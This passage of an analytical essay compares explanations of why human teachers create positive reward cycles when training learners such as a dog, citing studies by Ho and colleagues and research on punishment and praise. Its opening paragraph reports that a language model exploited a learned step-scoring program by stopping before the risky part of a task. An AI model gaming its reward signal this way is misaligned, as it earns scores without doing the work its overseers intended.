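The failures also arise differently. Fido returns to the same tile and earns the same praise again. A language model adds to its text with every step, so it never returns to an earlier state. The model in this study gained by stopping before the risky part of the task. The people who marked the steps were not watching a learner respond and could not change their marks when the model exploited them. The scores used in training came from a program that had learned to imitate those marks, and it rewarded replies that a person would have rejected.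 Other developers train their scorers without human marks. They have a model complete a solution many times from each step, then estimate the step's quality from the results. If a model exploits those scores, that reveals a weakness in adding up judgments of steps, but it is not evidence about human teachers.

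## Which explanation of the teachers fits all the results

The case for communication rests largely on elimination. A teacher who was designing incentives would avoid positive reward cycles, most people create them, and so most people are not designing incentives. This supports communication only if nothing else would lead people to create the cycles. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their two hypotheses don't cover every strategy, and the results suggest five explanations worth comparing:

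- Labeling: teachers mark each action as correct or incorrect. This is the communication hypothesis as Ho and colleagues modeled it.
- Myopic learner: teachers do use rewards as incentives, but for a learner that they think cares only about the next one.
- Improvement: teachers comment on whether an action is better or worse than the learner's current behavior.
- Oversight: teachers mean to provide incentives and don't foresee the loops.
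- Stages or tiles: teachers start with an easier lesson, such as staying on the path, or they reward the learner for being on a good kind of tile.

Several of these explanations could apply to the same teacher. Labeling and improvement are about what a reward means, the myopic explanation is about what the teacher believes about the learner, and the oversight explanation is about what the teacher fails to work out.

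In the table, "predicts" means the finding follows from the explanation. "Permits" means the explanation can account for the finding with an extra assumption, and "conflicts" means the explanation leads us to expect a different result.

| Finding | Labeling | Myopic learner | Improvement | Oversight | Stages or tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People create positive reward cycles | Predicts | Predicts | Permits, if loose | Predicts | Predicts |
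| Many reward any step onto the path | Conflicts | Conflicts | Permits | Permits | Predicts |
| Rewards shrink as the dog improves | Permits | Permits | Predicts | Permits | Permits |
| The same step earns praise or scolding, depending on the dog's past | Conflicts | Permits | Predicts | Permits | Predicts, if stages |
| Most people keep rewarding a dog that exploits them | Predicts | Predicts | Predicts | Conflicts, weakly | Permits |
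| In the corridor, people do best with a myopic, forgetful dog | Conflicts | Predicts | Conflicts | Predicts | Permits |

No explanation predicts every result, and labeling conflicts with the most. The last column has no conflicts, but it combines two ideas, so one can explain results that the other can't. Oversight also has less chance of conflicting with the results, because it predicts what teachers will miss but very little about what they will do.

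### Labels, or treats for a short-sighted dog

Suppose Fido is on the last tile of the path. His owner gives him a biscuit for going into the house and scolds him for stepping into the flowerbeds. If she is labeling, she does this because going in is right. If she thinks Fido cares only about the next reward, she does it because a biscuit (+1) beats a scolding (−0.5). Either way, she has no reason to add up what he could collect by circling the yard. Both kinds of owner create the same loop, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

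The formal definition leads to the same conclusion. Whether feedback contains a strict positive reward cycle depends on the learner's discount factor, γ. At γ = 0, an action is worth only its immediate feedback, and the owner's feedback contains no such cycle. The loops found at γ = 0.99 show that people's feedback was wrong for a very patient dog. They are evidence against the reinforcement explanation in general only if people thought they were training such a dog.

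Chuang and colleagues argue that people assume the opposite. In the corridor, people's "favorite student" had a discount factor of 0 and a learning rate of 0.9. Such a dog is predictable because the teacher doesn't have to consider later rewards, and easy to steer because the latest reward almost entirely determines what it prefers. Chuang and colleagues reason that people teach best when the learner resembles the one they have in mind, and conclude that people have this kind of learner in mind.

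But people could find a myopic dog easier to train without assuming that every dog is myopic. A patient dog's responses to rewards are harder to foresee, so success should fall as patience rises, whatever people assume. The corridor results therefore support the myopic explanation and the oversight explanation about equally. They count against the labeling explanation, because a teacher who only marked steps as right or wrong would have done just as well with an action-signaling dog as with the myopic one.

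*Social is special*, by Ho and colleagues, concedes that a myopic reward-maximizer, which ignores long-term rewards, could learn from the feedback people give. The paper goes too far in saying that people can train only this kind of reward-maximizer, since most of Knox and Stone's far-sighted robots learned their maze when the task continued after the goal.

In Experiments 2 and 3, participants expected a bonus based on how well the learner did alone afterwards. This counts slightly against the idea that people picture a dog working only for its next treat, because a teacher who took the bonus seriously had to believe that the dog would keep doing what it had learned once the rewards stopped. The dog could do so either because it had understood the message or because it had formed a habit.

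### What people's answers about dogs rule out

After Experiment 1a, participants said whether a dog would prefer various sequences of punishments and rewards to nothing. Every sequence began with a punishment, so a completely myopic dog, which cares only about the next thing that happens, would refuse them all. In 198 of the 312 answers (63%), people said the dog would want the sequence, which is evidence that they did not think of dogs as completely myopic.

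The answers are limited evidence because someone can believe that a dog would put up with two scoldings for four praises and still doubt that it would plan such a trade. They rule out teachers who think later rewards don't matter to dogs, but not teachers who think dogs choose one step at a time.

Similarly, the answers count against one version of the oversight explanation, that people create loops because they misjudge how a dog weighs a scolding against praise. Ho and colleagues used each person's own judgments of these weights, and 36 of 39 people still had a loop. But people may have known the value of each step without adding up the values around the loop, especially since they judged the moves in random order and with a different dog each time.

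A better test would be to show each teacher one of their own loops, with the feedback marked on it, and ask what the dog will do. A teacher who had overlooked the loop should predict that the dog will circle, and ask to change the rewards. A teacher who was labeling should predict that the dog will go home, because it can tell from the feedback where to go.

### A mistake that experts also make

The engineers who rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding toward its goal created a positive reward cycle, though they certainly meant the reward as something for the program to maximize and not as a message. Ho and colleagues remark that such cycles are a common mistake "even for those who understand reinforcement learning". This weakens their argument, because a mistake that people make when deliberately designing incentives is poor evidence that a teacher was signaling instead.

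Two years earlier, in *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues explained why the mistake is easy to make. They call it counterintuitive that rewarding steps forward can make a step back valuable. To prevent this, a teacher must plan ahead and may need to add many punishments to offset each reward. They conclude that this way of teaching does not come naturally to people. But many people trying to teach this way would fail because of the same difficulty, so it supports the oversight explanation just as well.

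Experiment 3 is the best evidence against the explanation that teachers overlooked the loop. The dog exploited the loop in front of its teacher, so a teacher who had missed it could now see it. On average, though, teachers of reward-maximizing dogs did not cut their rewards for intermediate steps any faster than other teachers did, which is why the table lists a conflict. The conflict is weak because the teachers had to work out for themselves that their praise was causing the dog to loop, whereas engineers who see a program go in circles can look up what it is maximizing.

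Comments in Ho's thesis show that some teachers did figure out how the learner worked, so people can switch to managing incentives once they understand it. But we can't tell from the comments what these teachers were doing before, because someone who had been labeling might make the same discovery and switch too.

### Praise for gains and too little blame for losses

The improvement explanation does well with scripted dogs, where rewards shrank as the dog got better and the same detour earned praise from some teachers and punishment from others. It has more trouble with the loops. In the yard, each move leads to just one new tile, s′, so we can write the advantage function that MacGlashan and colleagues proposed as

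A(s, a) = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the immediate gain or loss from the move in the task, such as the damage to a flowerbed, and V is the value of a tile given how the dog usually behaves. The last two terms have the form of the potential-based rewards that Ng, Harada and Russell proved to be safe, with V as the potential. If a teacher measured every move against the same usual behavior, her feedback would therefore leave the best route unchanged for a learner with the same discount factor, and it could not contain a strict positive reward cycle.

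With γ = 1, the dog would lose on the way back everything it had gained on the way forward. The total for the six-step loop would then equal the penalty for two steps into the garden, which is negative. In Experiment 1a, however, people gave the loop an average of +1.20.

If people comment on improvement, they do it imprecisely. They reward a dog for getting closer to the house, but when it moves away again, they don't punish it for all the progress it has lost. A teacher who adjusts rewards to the dog's ability can also make this mistake, so the improvement and oversight explanations fit together well.

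The idea that people teach in stages explains one result better than the advantage function does. If people first want the dog to stay off the green tiles and then want it to hurry, the detour is a success for the dog that used to cross the green tiles and a failure for the other two. This matches the sign of the average feedback in all three groups, whereas the advantage function predicts feedback near zero for the dog that had always taken the detour.

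The idea that teachers taught in stages fits the results from the yard less well. Dogs in Experiment 3 learned to stay on the path, so their teachers should have moved on to the second lesson and stopped rewarding backward steps. The averages in Ho's thesis show no clear sign that they did.

### Why people might praise a step backward

State training conflicts with labeling because a step away from the house is not a correct move. It also conflicts with the myopic explanation, because a dog that gets equal praise for going forward and back has no reason to prefer either. Another version of the communication hypothesis fits state training better. In *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues suggest that feedback signals to the learner how valuable an action is, including the value of what it leads to.

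Suppose reaching the house is worth 1, each step into the garden costs 1, and γ = 0.9. From the tile above the start, the three possible moves have these values if Fido makes the best choices afterwards:

| Move | What follows | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Up, along the path | He enters the house on the third move | 0.9² = 0.81 |
| Down, back to the start | He enters the house on the fifth move | 0.9⁴ = 0.66 |
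| Right, into the garden | He damages a flowerbed, then enters the house on the third move | −1 + 0.9² = −0.19 |

An owner who reported these values would reward steps in either direction along the path and punish the step into the garden, much as state trainers do. Her feedback would be accurate, since going back only delays Fido. But if he treated it as rewards to collect, he could keep collecting them forever by pacing back and forth.

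Unlike the idea that people simply reward good tiles, this version predicts that state trainers should give slightly less for a step back than for a step forward. But it can't explain the 15 people who punished backward steps, and it has trouble explaining sign changes, because the value of a detour doesn't depend on how the dog behaved earlier.

### When a reward does both jobs

Ho and colleagues expect that in many settings people use rewards both to signal and to reinforce. Their claim that people communicate is therefore weaker than the title of their article suggests. They say they have ruled out the possibility that people use feedback "purely as reinforcements".

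They also concede that a treat can probably mean "right" only because the dog likes treats, and leave later research to explain how something pleasant comes to communicate a message.

The action-signaling model assumes that the learner wants to do the right thing, but with a real dog, the biscuit may supply that motive. An owner can give one biscuit both to tell the dog that it made the right move and to make it glad that it did. When the two purposes call for the same feedback, as they do with a rat and a single lever, there may be no answer to which one the teacher had in mind.

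The nine-tile yard helps distinguish signaling from reinforcing because the two call for different feedback there, at least with a patient learner. Most people gave feedback that suited signaling. In the corridor, marking each step as right or wrong usually fails, and many people apparently rewarded wrong steps to lure the dog away from the door. So people don't always put signaling first. In both tasks, they seem to respond to the current step and what it should lead to next, without adding up what the learner could earn over many moves. That fits both the labeling in the yard and the luring in the corridor, and it doesn't require people to have one fixed theory of how learners work.

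Ho and colleagues also conclude that, since children and dogs are good at maximizing rewards, either people are completely ineffective at teaching with rewards or children and dogs understand the rewards as communication. There are other possibilities. A real dog might not look far enough ahead to find a loop, it might get tired of walking, or its owner might run out of treats.

### How people read rewards and punishments

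Research on punishment offers evidence that people find messages in feedback. *Punishment* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2020) summarizes four experiments in which people judged how punishments work. People expected a punishment that carried a clear message but left the offender no worse off to be as effective as one that made the offender worse off. In some situations they preferred the first kind. They also looked for the message in a punishment, and expected offenders to learn more when the message was easy to work out. The full article, *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (2021), calls punishments of the first kind "harmless".

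The loops can't provide this kind of evidence. A learner that only maximizes reward, myopic or not, should ignore a punishment that does it no harm, so people who expect such a punishment to work must be relying on something other than harm. But these are expectations about punishing people, who can work out what someone else means. They don't show that an owner expects the same of a dog, or that she is sending a message each time she gives it a biscuit.

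Ho and colleagues describe research by Meyer and others on how people interpret praise and criticism. When people thought a teacher didn't know how able they were, they took praise as good news and criticism as bad news. When they thought the teacher did know, this reversed, and praise suggested that the teacher had expected little of them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't produce this result, because it treats feedback only as a sign of whether an action was correct. They suggest adding the teacher's belief about the learner's competence, which would bring labeling closer to the improvement explanation.

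Schoneveld and Brummelman (2023), in *You did incredibly well!*, found something similar in 63 children aged 10 to 13. The children read about pairs of classmates who had both answered seven of ten questions correctly. When the teacher praised one and not the other, 76% of the children thought the praised classmate was less smart. When one got modest praise and the other inflated praise, such as "You did INCREDIBLY well!", 79% thought the classmate who got inflated praise was less smart. Most also thought this classmate had worked harder. Some explained that the praised child usually did worse, so they read the praise as a comment on improvement.

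The same study shows why evidence about receivers can't settle what teachers intend. Schoneveld and Brummelman also asked 106 primary school teachers what they would say to hypothetical pupils who had done well. The teachers inflated their praise 23% of the time for pupils from poor families and 14% for pupils from rich ones. Schoneveld and Brummelman regard the extra praise as well-intentioned. If so, the teachers meant to encourage these pupils, but classmates would have concluded from the praise that the pupils weren't very bright.

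The message also depends on what the receiver already believes. According to *What people learn from punishment*, observers learn that an act is wrong from seeing it punished when they are confident that the authority cares about justice but unsure what the rules are. Others can see the same punishment and instead conclude something about the authority. Mott and Solomon (2025) studied cases in which someone received a punishment aimed at what they had done but thought it was aimed at who they were, or the reverse. People predicted the offender's later behavior from what the offender believed the punishment was aimed at, not from its actual aim.

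Evidence about intentions has to come from the people who give the feedback. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, people could pay to punish players who had treated someone unfairly in a game played for money. They did so even when the offender would never find out, so they can't have been sending a message. They punished more often and more heavily when the offender would find out. This suggests that many also wanted to send a message, although some may just have wanted the offender to feel bad.

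A similar experiment could separate labeling from the myopic explanation. Teachers would train one dog by handing it biscuits, and another by leaving biscuits for it to find after a correct step. The second dog wouldn't know that anyone had put them there, so the biscuits would work just as well as an incentive but wouldn't show the dog what its teacher wants. Teachers who use rewards mainly to communicate should see little point in leaving them.
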